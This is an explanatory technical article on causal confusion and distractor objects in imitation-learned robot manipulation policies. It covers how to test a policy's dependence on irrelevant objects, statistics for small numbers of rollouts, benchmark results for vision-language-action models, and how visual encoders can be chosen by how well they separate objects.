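# Object-centric inputs and distractor masking against causal confusion in robot manipulation policies

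## How an irrelevant object comes to steer a robot policy

Imitation learning programs a robot by example. A person, or a script with full knowledge of the scene, performs a task many times while the system records the camera images and the action that followed each one. A neural network, the policy, then learns to predict the action from the images. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats this as ordinary supervised learning and needs no reward signal or practice in the environment. However, a cloned policy may base its actions on something that merely accompanied the right action in the demonstrations, such as a background colour or a box beside the target, and then fail when that thing changes. Researchers call this well-documented weakness causal confusion.

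The arcade game Pong gives a simple example. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, the first side to reach 21 points wins, and the score appears at the top of the screen. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) trained two policies to clone an expert player, one on the original frames and one on frames with the score masked out, and then tested each on both kinds of frames. The figures are the average winning margin in points over four training runs.

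| Training images | Score shown at test | Score masked at test |
|---|---|---|
| Score visible | 3.1 | −15.6 |
| Score masked | 15.9 | 16.6 |

The policy trained without seeing the score had less information but played far better, even when the score was shown again. The other policy had learnt to use the digits, and when they disappeared it went from winning narrowly to losing heavily (with a wide spread between runs, ±9.2), although the ball and both paddles were still visible.

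### What the loss rewards

For one recorded image s and expert action a, the training loss is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's action:

L(s, a) = −log π(a | f(s))

Here f is the visual encoder, the network that turns a camera image into the features the policy uses, and π(a | f(s)) is the probability the policy assigns to the expert's action. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Robot arms have continuous actions, so their policies often minimise squared error instead, which is equivalent if the noise is assumed to be Gaussian with fixed variance.

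The training loss contains the expert's action but not the reasons for it. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the consequence. Let u stand for the factors that cause the action (the position of the target, the instruction) and v for everything else in view. The right action depends on u alone, but a policy can learn to rely on v when u and v are not independent in the training data, so that p(u, v) ≠ p(u)p(v). In the extreme case, v reveals u completely. A policy that computes its action from v can then assign the same probability to every recorded action as one that computes it from u, which gives the two policies the same loss. Which policy training produces depends on other things, such as how easily the network can extract each feature. Xing and colleagues suspect that networks come to rely on features that differ greatly between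 datasets, because networks tend to learn simple patterns first.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, supplied much of the vocabulary. They divide the contents of an observation into causes, which influence the expert's action, and nuisance variables, which do not influence it but may still correlate with it. Their illustration is a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded braking very well and is useless on the road. Mask the dashboard and the cloned policy has to attend to the pedestrian.

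Testing the policy on held-out demonstrations does not reveal the mistake, because the nuisance variable correlates with the action in those demonstrations too. De Haan and colleagues point to earlier driving experiments in a simulated city, where policies given the car's past trajectory predicted held-out expert actions better than policies without it (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). When driving in the simulator, however, the policies given the trajectory covered about half the distance, 145 against 269, and had nearly twice the collisions. Park and colleagues found that validation accuracy during training did not track the game score in a version of Pong with the previous action printed on the screen.

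The failure can appear even if no one tampers with the scene, because once the policy is in control, its own actions determine what it sees next. The Pong policy probably got only 3.1 points with the score visible because it made mistakes the expert did not make, so the digits no longer matched the state of play as they had in the recordings and stopped being a useful cue. A difference like this between training and use is called a distribution shift.

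*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) argues that none of this is really a causal problem. In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, the learner could observe every relevant variable. Given unlimited data covering every combination of circumstances, the paper argues, behavioural cloning would recover the expert's behaviour, so the fault lies in finite data or in a network that cannot represent the expert's policy. This seems right for observed nuisance variables, such as an object on the table in front of the camera. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) distinguishes these from unobserved confounders, which the expert could see and the learner cannot. But the argument depends on the data covering every combination. If a cue and a cause always vary together in the demonstrations, more demonstrations of the same kind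 will not separate them. Separating them requires different data, a constraint on the policy, or, as de Haan and colleagues proposed, interventions that test which variables matter.

### From the scoreboard to the tabletop

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup. The demonstrator puts the cup in a new place each time, but always leaves a cardboard box ten centimetres to its right. The box is a distractor, an object in view that the correct action does not depend on. In these recordings, "reach ten centimetres to the left of the box" and "reach for the cup" produce the same motion in every frame, and the box is larger and easier to find. If someone then moves the box to the other side of the table, a policy that learnt the rule about the box will miss the cup.

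A physical experiment in *CUPID* (2025) has this structure, with the background in place of the box. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. The demonstrations showed both motions equally often, but each motion appeared more often with one background colour. In the tests, the background was always white, the colour more often paired with the horizontal pull. The method being evaluated traced failures back to individual demonstrations and singled out horizontal pulls against a white background. After the data were rebalanced on that basis, the policy succeeded in 84% of its attempts at the task.

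*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the case closest to a cluttered table. ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), a policy that predicts a short sequence of actions at a time, controlled a simulated two-armed robot. One arm had to pick up a red cube from a random spot in a 20 cm square and hand it to the other arm. Six other cubes stood on the table in every demonstration, always in the same colours and places. ACT completed 89% of the transfers with those cubes present, but only 23% when they were removed and the task was otherwise unchanged.

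Chen and colleagues present this as causal confusion. The policy plainly depended on the cubes in some way, but the experiment doesn't establish why. Cubes that never move cannot correlate with an action that varies from one demonstration to the next, and the policy had never seen a bare table, so the unfamiliar scene may explain the failures instead. The partial scores fit that explanation rather well. On the bare table the arm still mostly found its target, touching the red cube in 87% of attempts, but it lifted the cube in only 54%.

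In the same paper, Chen and colleagues also trained ACT on scenes in which the extra cubes varied in colour and position, so the policy could not rely on a fixed arrangement. When these scenes always contained six cubes, success on the bare table was still only 34%. When the number varied evenly between one and six, success rose to 91%. This also suggests that much of the original collapse occurred because the emptier table was unlike the scenes the network was trained on.

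### Correlated distractors and unfamiliar clutter

Papers often use one name for two failures. In causal confusion proper, the distractor was present in the demonstrations and correlated with the expert's actions, so the policy learnt to use it. The second failure is distribution shift without a misleading correlation. Here it comes from unfamiliar clutter, which the policy cannot have learnt anything about because it was absent from the demonstrations. The encoder turns images containing this clutter into features unlike those in training, and training did not determine how the policy should act on such features. The two failures are easily confused because causal confusion also becomes visible only when conditions differ from those in training.

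Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters, When?*, studied clutter that appears only at test time. They trained ACT on 100 clean demonstrations for each of two simulated pick-and-place tasks, one with a fixed container and one with a moving container. Success rates were 98.5% and 99.7% in clean scenes, but fell to 39.5% and 14.0% when lookalike objects and containers were added. On a physical arm, the same kind of clutter reduced successes from 17 and 16 out of 20 trials to zero on both tasks.

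In the second task, with three competing objects of the target's colour on the table, the policy picked up the right object in only 39.2% of rollouts. After a correct pick, it lifted the object 93.8% of the time, and after a lift, it placed the object 95.5% of the time, so the problem was its choice of object. This also shows that the two failures are not completely distinct. In a clean scene, the target is the only object of its colour, so the demonstrations gave the policy no reason to learn more than the colour.

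Clearing the table before recording demonstrations does not prevent causal confusion. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robots that follow written instructions, notes that a policy trained on scenes with a single usable object may ignore the instruction and act on that object, and counts this as a form of causal confusion. Its training scenes therefore include distractors, so that each scene offers several plausible goals.

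A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large pretrained policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. A distractor can disrupt such a model far more by taking the target's usual place than by resembling the target. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark of visual robustness, tests π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that succeeded in 97.2% of simulated rollouts under normal conditions. Distractors that shared the target's category, colour, shape or function lowered its success rate by 3 to 9 percentage points. When the target was elsewhere and a distractor took its usual place, success fell to 22.25%. On a physical arm, the same change lowered success from 100% to 10% in ten trials of a pick-and-place task.

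So a model that copes well with lookalikes can still depend heavily on a regularity in its demonstrations, in this case the target's usual position. Part of the drop in performance may occur simply because the target's new position is unfamiliar. But across the models tested, the gripper also touched the distractor but not the target much more often, as one would expect if the policy were reaching for a remembered position.

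This is why fixing one failure may not fix the other. Fixing the cardboard box problem requires breaking the link between box and cup, by moving the box around in the demonstrations or hiding it in some of them. That teaches the network nothing about a kettle it has never seen. Handling the kettle requires features that stay stable when new objects appear. But an encoder with very stable features would represent the box as faithfully as the cup, and the loss would still favour using the box if it helped predict the demonstrated actions.

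Even with unfamiliar clutter, a policy needs more than a stable internal state to succeed. Chavan and colleagues pasted synthetic distractors into their demonstration images, which raised simulated success under clutter to 100% in the task with the fixed container but only to 64% in the second task. The resulting policy's internal state barely changed when distractors appeared. A variant that also received crops of the target and guidance on where to attend reached 88.5% in the second task. Its internal state changed more when distractors appeared, but it encoded the container's position more clearly.

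### Four places to intervene

One approach is to choose a visual encoder whose features keep the objects in a scene separate. Another is to change the training procedure, for instance by hiding whole objects at random so that the policy cannot rely on any single one. A third is to replace the input image with a set of vectors, ideally one for each object. A fourth is to remove the distractors from the image before it reaches the policy, using a segmentation mask (a map that marks which pixels or patches belong to a given object). This requires a person or an algorithm to identify the distractors first.

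## Testing whether a policy depends on irrelevant objects

Before choosing a remedy, an engineer needs to know which irrelevant objects, if any, a policy depends on. The most direct test is to change one object, leave everything else alone and see whether the robot behaves differently. In the earlier notation, this test holds u (the factors that cause the action) fixed and changes only v.

### Changing one object at a time

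The test starts from a set of reproducible scenes. A simulator can restore a saved scene exactly. On a real table, the tester can mark where each object stands or line the objects up with a saved camera image.

The tester then makes a single change. Removing an object tests whether the policy depends on its presence. Swapping it for another object of similar size tests whether its identity matters, and recolouring it tests whether its colour matters. Adding an object tests how clutter affects the policy. Removal leaves the scene emptier than the demonstrations, which made Chen and colleagues' red cube experiment hard to interpret, so a swap often gives a clearer answer.

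The first measurement is the change in the predicted action. If o is the original image, o′ the image after the change and l the instruction, then

d = ‖π(o, l) − π(o′, l)‖

where π(o, l) now stands for the predicted action itself. For a policy that predicts gripper positions, d is a distance in centimetres. Many current policies generate actions from random noise, so they give slightly different answers to the same image. The tester should use the same noise for both images, or check that d exceeds the normal spread of predictions for the unchanged image.

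Computing d does not require the robot to move, so the tester can do it for thousands of frames. But a different action may still complete the task, and small errors can add up over a long motion. The tester therefore also measures the success rate over complete rollouts, with and without the change, from the same starting positions. The tester repeats both measurements for each object and many starting positions, and ideally for several copies of the policy trained with different random seeds, since networks trained on the same demonstrations may pick up different cues. Some systems run a similar check while the robot is operating to decide which objects to hide from the policy.

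A policy that ignored its cameras would pass all of these tests, so the tester also needs to make changes that the policy should respond to. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made such changes to LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. They moved the target, removed it, replaced it with an unrelated object, or replaced the instruction with nonsense, and the VLAs still followed nearly the same trajectories. In one case the arm reached for a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer there.

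Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on a physical arm in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*. They put one object on the table and asked for a different one. π0.5 and two versions of its predecessor, π0, usually picked up the one on the table anyway, often in more than 75% of rollouts.

An added object can also cause failures by getting in the way. Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025), in *Distracted Robot*, placed between 1 and 12 random household objects in simulated scenes. They kept these objects a minimum distance from the target and discarded scenes in which more than half of the target was hidden. Even so, π0 hit a distractor in 84% of the scenes. It completed 47.0% of the tasks, but only 9.3% without touching a distractor. Some failures may therefore be collisions rather than visual confusion. Recording which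 object the gripper reaches first helps distinguish the two.

### Training with and without the cue

Changing the test scene can show that a policy is sensitive to an object, but not whether the policy learnt to use that object or merely reacts to an unfamiliar scene. A two-by-two design can help separate these explanations. The tester trains one policy with the suspected cue and one without it, then tests both policies in both conditions, as Park and colleagues did with the Pong score.

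In one set of demonstrations, the cardboard box would always be ten centimetres to the right of the cup, and in the other there would be no box. The two explanations predict different results.

| Demonstrations | Test scene | If the policy learns to use the box | If any unfamiliar scene causes failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| With box | With box | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| With box | No box | Fails | Fails |
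| No box | With box | Succeeds | Fails |
| No box | No box | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The two explanations differ only in the third row. In Pong, the policy trained with the score displayed lost 18.7 points when the score was removed, while the policy trained without it lost only 0.7 points when it was added. This suggests that the first policy had learnt to use the score. Chen and colleagues measured 89% with the extra cubes and 23% without them, which correspond to the first two rows, where both explanations give the same result.

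The design isn't conclusive, because adding an object may disturb a network less than removing one. A further test keeps the same objects in the scene but moves the box to the other side of the cup, ten centimetres to its left. A policy that follows the box will reach twenty centimetres to the left of the cup, but there is no reason to expect a policy that is merely disrupted by the change to miss by that distance in that direction.

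### Why held-out demonstrations miss the problem

Accuracy on held-out demonstrations cannot replace these tests, because those demonstrations contain the same correlation as the training data. A policy that follows the box and a policy that follows the cup get the same score on them, no matter how many frames the tester holds out.

Park and colleagues trained a policy on the version of Pong with the previous action printed on the screen and measured its validation accuracy on five held-out expert demonstrations over 100 epochs. This accuracy did not track the game score, so choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy could have selected a poor player.

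The printed number helps predict the expert's next action on held-out games if the expert tends to repeat its last action. Once the policy is playing, however, the number shows the policy's own last action, so a policy that copies it will repeat its own mistakes.

Held-out demonstrations are still useful if the tester moves the box in each image and keeps the expert's recorded action as the correct answer. This breaks the correlation between the box's position and the expert's action, so accuracy falls for the policy that follows the box but not for the one that follows the cup. The edits have to look natural, or the test will also measure how the policy reacts to badly edited images.

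### Three kinds of distractor

*Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of distractor. Random distractors have nothing in common with the target. Semantic distractors, such as a fork when the target is a spoon, resemble it in appearance or use. Attribute distractors belong to the target's category but differ in a property such as colour.

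Adding random objects mainly tests whether the policy's visual features remain reliable in a busier scene. It is the weakest test of whether the policy can identify its target, although a random selection may include lookalikes. Rasouli and colleagues saw policies pick up a screwdriver instead of a spoon, and a blue can of spam instead of a can of 7UP. Adding objects does not always reduce success. In one of the two tasks that Song and colleagues simulated, putting a carrot on a plate, success rose slightly with a moderate number of distractors, then fell as more were added. They suggest that the fuller scenes were closer to those in the models' pretraining data.

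Semantic distractors test whether the policy can tell the target from similar objects. With 18 of them on the table, π0 put the spoon on the towel in only 43.0% of rollouts.

Attribute distractors test whether the policy uses the whole instruction, since the object's name alone no longer identifies it. When the instruction was to put the green spoon on the towel, π0's success rate fell from 86% with no distractors to 75% with four. When the instruction specified the spoon with the green handle, it fell from 85% to 57%. Both sets of scenes contained the same kinds of object, so the wording of the instruction seems to matter as well as the clutter.

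A harder variant adds exact copies of the target, so only position distinguishes it. *LENS* (2026) tested π0.5 this way on LIBERO tasks that specify a bowl by its location, and reports that success fell from 85% to 50% over 100 episodes.

If the robot can also pick up the distractors, the success rate alone doesn't distinguish choosing the wrong object from failing to lift the right one. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives half a point for reaching the correct object and half for lifting it. Its category test has one target and five objects of other categories, and its attribute test has one target and two objects of the same category. The baseline for reaching the right object is the rate expected from random choice, which is one in six in the first test and one in three in the second. GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, reached the right object fairly often but rarely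 lifted it. Its low success rate alone would have made it seem confused about the target, when its main problem was grasping.

### What an attention map can show

Researchers often support claims about what a policy relies on by overlaying a heat map on the camera image. Park and colleagues made their heat maps by averaging the absolute values of the encoder's features at each position in the image. In a driving game, the map for a policy trained with ordinary behavioral cloning was bright around the player's car and the scoreboard but not around approaching cars.

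Such a map shows where the encoder's features are active, but the action also depends on what the later layers do with those features. Suppose the feature at the box has a value of 5 and the feature at the cup has a value of 0.5, and the next layer multiplies the box feature by 0 and the cup feature by 2. The map is ten times brighter at the box, but the box feature contributes 0 to the action and the cup feature contributes 1. A feature's location can also be misleading, because deeper layers combine information from different parts of the image. A feature at the position of the cup may partly describe the box.

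Maps based on the attention weights of a transformer (a network in which each image patch draws information from the others) have a similar limitation. A large weight shows that information passed from one patch to another, but not that the action would have been different without it. An attention map is a good way to choose which object to change first, but finding out whether the action depends on that object requires changing it.

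### How many rollouts are enough

Success rates from real robots often come from very few attempts, so a difference between them can look large and still may be due to chance. For example, a policy might succeed in 8 of 20 rollouts (40%) with the box on the table and in 14 of 20 (70%) without it.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with such a count. For small samples, a good choice is the Wilson interval,

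(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed success rate, n the number of rollouts and z = 1.96. For 8 out of 20, this gives (0.496 ± 0.235)/1.192, or 22% to 61%. For 14 out of 20, it gives (0.796 ± 0.223)/1.192, or 48% to 85%.

The success rates could really differ even though their intervals overlap, so it is more useful to estimate the size of the difference. The simplest formula gives an interval of 1 to 59 percentage points, and a more careful one built from the two Wilson intervals (Newcombe's method) gives −1 to 54. The box may therefore have almost no effect, or it may lower the success rate by more than 50 percentage points, and whether the result counts as statistically significant depends on the formula. With 200 rollouts in each condition and the same success rates, the intervals would be 33% to 47% and 63% to 76%, leaving little doubt that the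 difference is real.

Song and colleagues used 200 rollouts for each condition, but their results are still somewhat noisy. Their success rates for the green spoon were 86, 80, 73, 68 and 75% as the number of attribute distractors rose from zero to four, and the final increase could be due to chance. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) used only ten trials for each configuration in a cluttered pick-and-place task. Seven successes in ten would give a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 89%. Ten trials can still reveal a very large effect, such as the fall from 100% to 10% in the physical test of *LIBERO-VPro*.

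Testing on matched scenes gives more information from the same number of rollouts. If each scene appears once with the box and once without, the tester can count only the scenes where the outcome changed. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) used this approach to compare a new method with a baseline on 1,506 simulated tasks. When the camera moved, only the new method succeeded on 71 tasks and only the baseline on 9. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split this uneven would be extremely unlikely. With a different underlying model, the split was 31 to 28, which is consistent with chance.

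Comparing policies on the same scenes can also reveal differences that aren't visible in their average success rates. In Rasouli and colleagues' cluttered scenes, π0 and another VLA, CogACT, had nearly the same success rate, but only about 45% of CogACT's successes were in scenes that π0 also completed.

All of these intervals describe one trained policy, so they do not measure how much the result varies between training runs. Measuring that variation requires training the policy several times.

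### How a weak policy can look robust

If a policy's success rate is s₀ in the original scene and s₁ after the change, the absolute drop is s₀ − s₁ and the relative drop is (s₀ − s₁)/s₀. The two can give quite different impressions, as Rasouli and colleagues' results show.

| Policy | Original scenes (%) | Cluttered scenes (%) | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | 17.3 | 11.7 | 5.6 | 32 |
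| OpenVLA | 53.3 | 26.2 | 27.1 | 51 |
| SpatialVLA | 58.7 | 24.0 | 34.7 | 59 |
| π0 | 71.1 | 47.0 | 24.1 | 34 |
| CogACT | 74.3 | 48.0 | 26.3 | 35 |

Octo lost about the same fraction of its success rate as π0 and CogACT. Its absolute drop was by far the smallest because its success rate was low to begin with; a policy that always failed would have an absolute drop of zero. Octo and OpenVLA each ran on only some of the tasks, so their figures are not strictly comparable with the rest.

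The relative drop is very noisy when s₀ is small. If a policy goes from two successes in 20 rollouts to one, the relative drop is 50%, even though only one rollout changed the count. It is safest to report both success rates and the number of rollouts, and to avoid drawing conclusions about robustness from a policy that rarely completes the original task.

### Current results on backgrounds and added objects

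In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten VLAs on LIBERO tasks with new textures on the walls and work surfaces. The drop in success rate varied widely between models. WorldVLA fell from 79.1% to 14.5% and OpenVLA from 76.5% to 25.3%, while π0 fell from 94.2% to 78.5%. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA fine-tuned differently, fell only from 97.1% to 92.4%. A variant without the wrist camera did just as well, at 92.5%, so the camera's close-up view, which excludes most of the background, does not seem to explain the model's robustness. Zhou and colleagues also found that the effect of a changed environment depended on the model and the set of tasks.

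More recent models do well on this part of the benchmark. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a model that succeeds on 98.2% of the original tasks and 94.1% with changed backgrounds. π0.5 and another VLA, X-VLA, score even higher with changed backgrounds.

The headline results of *LIBERO-Plus* don't isolate the effect of added objects, because its "layout" category combines them with changes to the target's position. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, adding objects lowered success only marginally for five of the ten models, including π0. *LIBERO-PRO* changes the appearance and position of objects but has no separate test with added distractors.

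Physical tests by Vo and colleagues had a very different result. They fine-tuned π0, π0-FAST (a variant that represents actions differently), π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 on 2,000 demonstrations, each with a single object on the table beside a bin. All four succeeded in at least 80% of rollouts when the target was alone, but success fell below 10% as the number of distractors rose to seven. Each condition had 100 rollouts, so sampling error cannot explain a drop that large.

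The training data probably account for much of the difference. LIBERO scenes already contain several objects, and the target stays near its usual place. A policy that has memorized that place can ignore a new object without knowing what the target looks like. Consistent with this, Fei and colleagues found that success dropped sharply when the target moved. In Vo and colleagues' demonstrations, by contrast, a policy could succeed by picking up whatever was on the table. A small drop in success when objects are added is therefore weak evidence that a policy attends to the right object, unless the target's position also varies.

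The background results do not carry over to the physical robot either. Vo and colleagues tried four changes with only the target on the table, running 50 rollouts for each. Scattering coloured papers on the table typically lowered the unmodified models' success rates by 10 to 15 percentage points, and a patterned tablecloth lowered them by a further 5 to 15. A new backdrop behind the table had only a mild effect on three of the four models. The fourth, π0.5, declined sharply with the new backdrop and fell almost to zero with the coloured papers, even though it is among the best models on the simulated backgrounds of *LIBERO-Plus*. An engineer who fine-tunes such a model on new demonstrations therefore has to repeat the background test on the resulting policy.

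## Choosing a visual encoder by how well it separates objects

If a policy fails when irrelevant objects appear, one fairly simple change is to replace its visual encoder. Many pretrained encoders are freely available, and an engineer can try another one without recording new demonstrations. But training and testing a policy for every candidate is slow. In *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2026), a full run with one small encoder on a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks took about 30 hours. Researchers have therefore looked for quick measurements of the encoder alone that predict how well a policy using it will perform. Hsu et al., in *What Makes Certain Pre-Trained Visual Representations Better for Robotic Learning?*, correlated several such measurements with the success of cloned policies.

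The best-known candidate criterion for choosing an encoder for cluttered scenes is emergent segmentation, the degree to which an encoder's attention outlines objects even though it was never trained to segment. The idea is that an encoder that separates a cup from its surroundings should represent the cup in much the same way when a kettle appears beside it.

### How to score emergent segmentation

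The score applies to vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into a grid of patches and represent each patch as a vector. Most ViTs also have one extra vector, the class token, which gathers information from all the patches in each of a series of attention blocks. Each block contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own attention weights.

Let aₕᵢ be the weight that the class token gives to patch i in head h of the last block. The average over all H heads is

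āᵢ = (1/H) Σₕ aₕᵢ

This gives one number per patch, or a coarse map of where the class token gets its information. A fixed rule then turns the map into a mask by marking the most strongly attended areas. The Jaccard index, also called intersection over union, compares this mask A with the true mask B of the object:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the rule marks 30 patches, the object covers 20, and 15 patches are in both sets. The union contains 30 + 20 − 15 = 35 patches, so J = 15/35 = 0.43. If the encoder attended only to the 15 shared patches, the index would rise to 15/20 = 0.75. If it attended to all 196 patches of a 14 × 14 grid, the index would fall to 20/196 = 0.10, even though the mask would include the whole object.

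*What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (Burns, Witzel and colleagues, 2023) averages this index over the validation images of PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with hand-drawn object outlines. The calculation needs no training or robot data. It also doesn't depend on the robot's task, so an encoder has the same score whether the robot has to pick up the cup or the box.

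### Fifteen encoders under visual changes

Burns and colleagues compared 15 encoders, ten ViTs and five ResNets, an older type of convolutional network. Four of the 15 were designed for robot manipulation or control. R3M and VIP learnt from first-person video of people handling objects, and two versions of MVP learnt from similar images by filling in hidden patches. Most of the others learnt from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with or without the labels.

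The encoders stayed frozen while a small network on top of them learnt to predict the expert's actions from ten demonstrations. Five of the ten simulated tasks took place in a kitchen (such as opening a microwave) and five on a tabletop (such as hammering a nail). Using two camera angles and three random seeds for each task produced 60 policies per encoder. Each policy then ran in ten altered versions of its scene, without further training. Some versions changed the lighting or textures, and others added one, three or nine household objects.

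R3M and VIP comfortably beat the standard encoders in the original scenes, but in the altered scenes the best of the four manipulation encoders ranked only seventh out of 15. An ordinary ViT trained to classify ImageNet photographs did better than R3M and MVP, although R3M's training set had more than three times as many images. DINO, a ViT trained without labels to produce similar features for differently altered copies of a photograph, outperformed R3M, VIP and the larger MVP under every type of change except added objects in the tabletop tasks.

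That exception matters here because added objects are the change most similar to distractors. Burns and colleagues point out that their figure for added objects averages over all three amounts of clutter, which favours encoders that started with a high success rate. As the number of objects rose, the success rates of several of the ViTs trained without labels fell less than those of R3M and VIP. An engineer comparing final success rates might therefore choose a different encoder from one comparing drops.

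Among the ten ViTs, the Jaccard index correlated strongly with average success in the altered scenes. Burns and colleagues compared it with three other predictors:

- Success in the original scenes had a positive relationship with success in the altered ones, but with large exceptions. The smaller version of MVP fell from 39.9% to 6.6%.
- ImageNet accuracy, measured by training a linear classifier on the frozen features, was a poor predictor for ViTs.
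- Shape bias is the share of an encoder's decisions that follow an object's shape when its shape and texture suggest different categories. It correlated strongly with success among the ResNets but only weakly among the ViTs.

Burns and colleagues plotted success against the number of added objects and found that the ViTs with the highest Jaccard index still performed best, even though an encoder that outlines objects well may outline the new ones too. In an example that contrasts two encoders, they report that accuracy dropped by 37% with distractors when the encoder's attention segmented objects and by 85% when it did not. If these are relative drops, a policy that succeeded in 60% of rollouts on a clear table would succeed in 38% with distractors using the first encoder and 9% using the second. In the accompanying images, MVP's attention moves to a box of sugar that is irrelevant to the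 task.

### How much weight the correlation can bear

The study involved thousands of simulated evaluations, so each encoder's success rate is fairly precise. But the correlation is across encoders, and there were only ten ViTs. With ten data points, an observed correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.95. The ten are also not independent, since they include two sizes of MoCo v3 (another encoder trained without labels), two versions of MVP and two generations of DINO.

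The comparison with ImageNet accuracy and shape bias is also uneven, because those two correlations cover fewer encoders. Both metrics require a trained classifier, so Burns and colleagues left out the five encoders that had none available. This leaves seven ViTs, compared with ten for the Jaccard index, and only three ResNets. The three missing ViTs all learnt by filling in hidden patches. They include MVP, the paper's example of an encoder whose attention does not segment, and its smaller version did very badly in the altered scenes. If all three have low Jaccard scores and low success, they could account for a good part of the Jaccard index's advantage.

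Another possible explanation is that DINO and MoCo v3 train on copies of photographs with altered colours and added blur, while MVP does not. Features trained to ignore colour changes should be more reliable under new lighting and textures, whether or not the encoder's attention outlines objects. Burns and colleagues conclude that the choice of alterations matters more than whether the training uses labels. Training on altered images explains the results with added objects less well, because adding an object is unlike changing colours. The results with one, three and nine added objects are therefore probably the best evidence that segmentation itself helps.

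The physical test compared only two encoders, MoCo v3 and MVP. After training on 50 demonstrations, a two-armed robot had to pick up a screwdriver placed in new positions and lit from a different direction. It succeeded in 4 of 10 rollouts with MoCo v3 and in none with MVP, a difference that could be due to chance (two-sided Fisher exact test, p ≈ 0.09). With MVP, the robot usually failed to locate the screwdriver, whereas with MoCo v3 it located the screwdriver reliably and tended to fail at the grasp. This pattern is consistent with segmentation helping the robot find objects, but the encoders also differ in their training images and method, and the test added no distractors.

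A more basic limitation is that the added objects were absent from the demonstrations, so the tests measured how well the policies coped with unfamiliar clutter, not causal confusion. In the kitchen tasks, a policy could have relied on a misleading cue by locating the microwave from the position of the stove, since the simulator moved the whole kitchen together at the start of each episode. None of the ten changes moved one part of the kitchen relative to another, so the tests would not have revealed this.

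### Predicting success from the whole scene

Dong and colleagues propose a broader measurement, which is how accurately a simple probe can recover the complete state of a simulated scene from the encoder's features. The state includes each object's position, orientation, size and material, as well as the lighting, the robot's joint angles and its gripper's pose.

The probe averages the encoder's features inside a box drawn around an object, and a single linear layer predicts the object's state from that average. A second linear layer predicts the state of the scene from the average over the whole image. To combine these very different quantities, Dong and colleagues rescale each one across the encoders under comparison. If rₘₐ is the result of encoder m on quantity a, where higher is better, the score is

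Sₘ = mean over a of (rₘₐ − minₐ) / (maxₐ − minₐ)

where minₐ and maxₐ are the worst and best results of any encoder on that quantity. For example, results of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 become 0, 0.75 and 1. The score therefore depends on which other encoders are in the comparison and has no meaning for one encoder alone.

Dong and colleagues computed this score for nine encoders, including DINO, DINOv2, MoCo v3, R3M and CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. They then trained policies on the frozen encoders with 50 demonstrations per task and measured success over 100 rollouts per task. The tasks came from the simulators MetaWorld (simple, somewhat cartoonish scenes), RoboCasa (realistic kitchens) and SimplerEnv (imitations of the physical setups of Google's robot and the WidowX arm). The table shows the correlation between each predictor and the success rate.

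| Predictor | MetaWorld | RoboCasa | SimplerEnv, Google | SimplerEnv, WidowX | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on five demonstrations | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.62 | −0.13 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.59 | 0.24 | −0.66 | −0.25 | −0.02 |
| Shape bias | −0.91 | −0.29 | 0.63 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| Segmentation | −0.27 | 0.53 | −0.48 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Full state | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

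The full state was the only predictor with a clearly positive correlation in all four settings. Segmentation was a reasonably good predictor only in RoboCasa, where the policy has to locate objects precisely in varied kitchens. Shape bias had a correlation of −0.91 in one simulator and 0.63 in another, which is a reason to be cautious about studies with so few encoders.

Dong and colleagues also measure the size of the ranking errors. For each encoder, they find the wrongly ordered pair with the largest gap in success rate, then average these gaps. The average was 3.5 percentage points for the full state, 6.8 for the policy trained on five demonstrations and 10.5 for segmentation. The probe took about four minutes for a ResNet and twelve for a ViT on one GPU.

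The lead over the other predictors is not quite as consistent as the table suggests. The policies trained on five demonstrations were tested on only five episodes per task. With 100 episodes, their correlation in MetaWorld rose to 0.89, above the 0.69 of the full state, but this took about ten hours and did not help in the other simulators. The sample is also very small. With only nine encoders, the correlation of 0.69 for the WidowX tasks has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.93. In those tasks, the score overrated an encoder trained to fill in hidden patches, because that encoder was best at recovering position and size, which mattered little for success.

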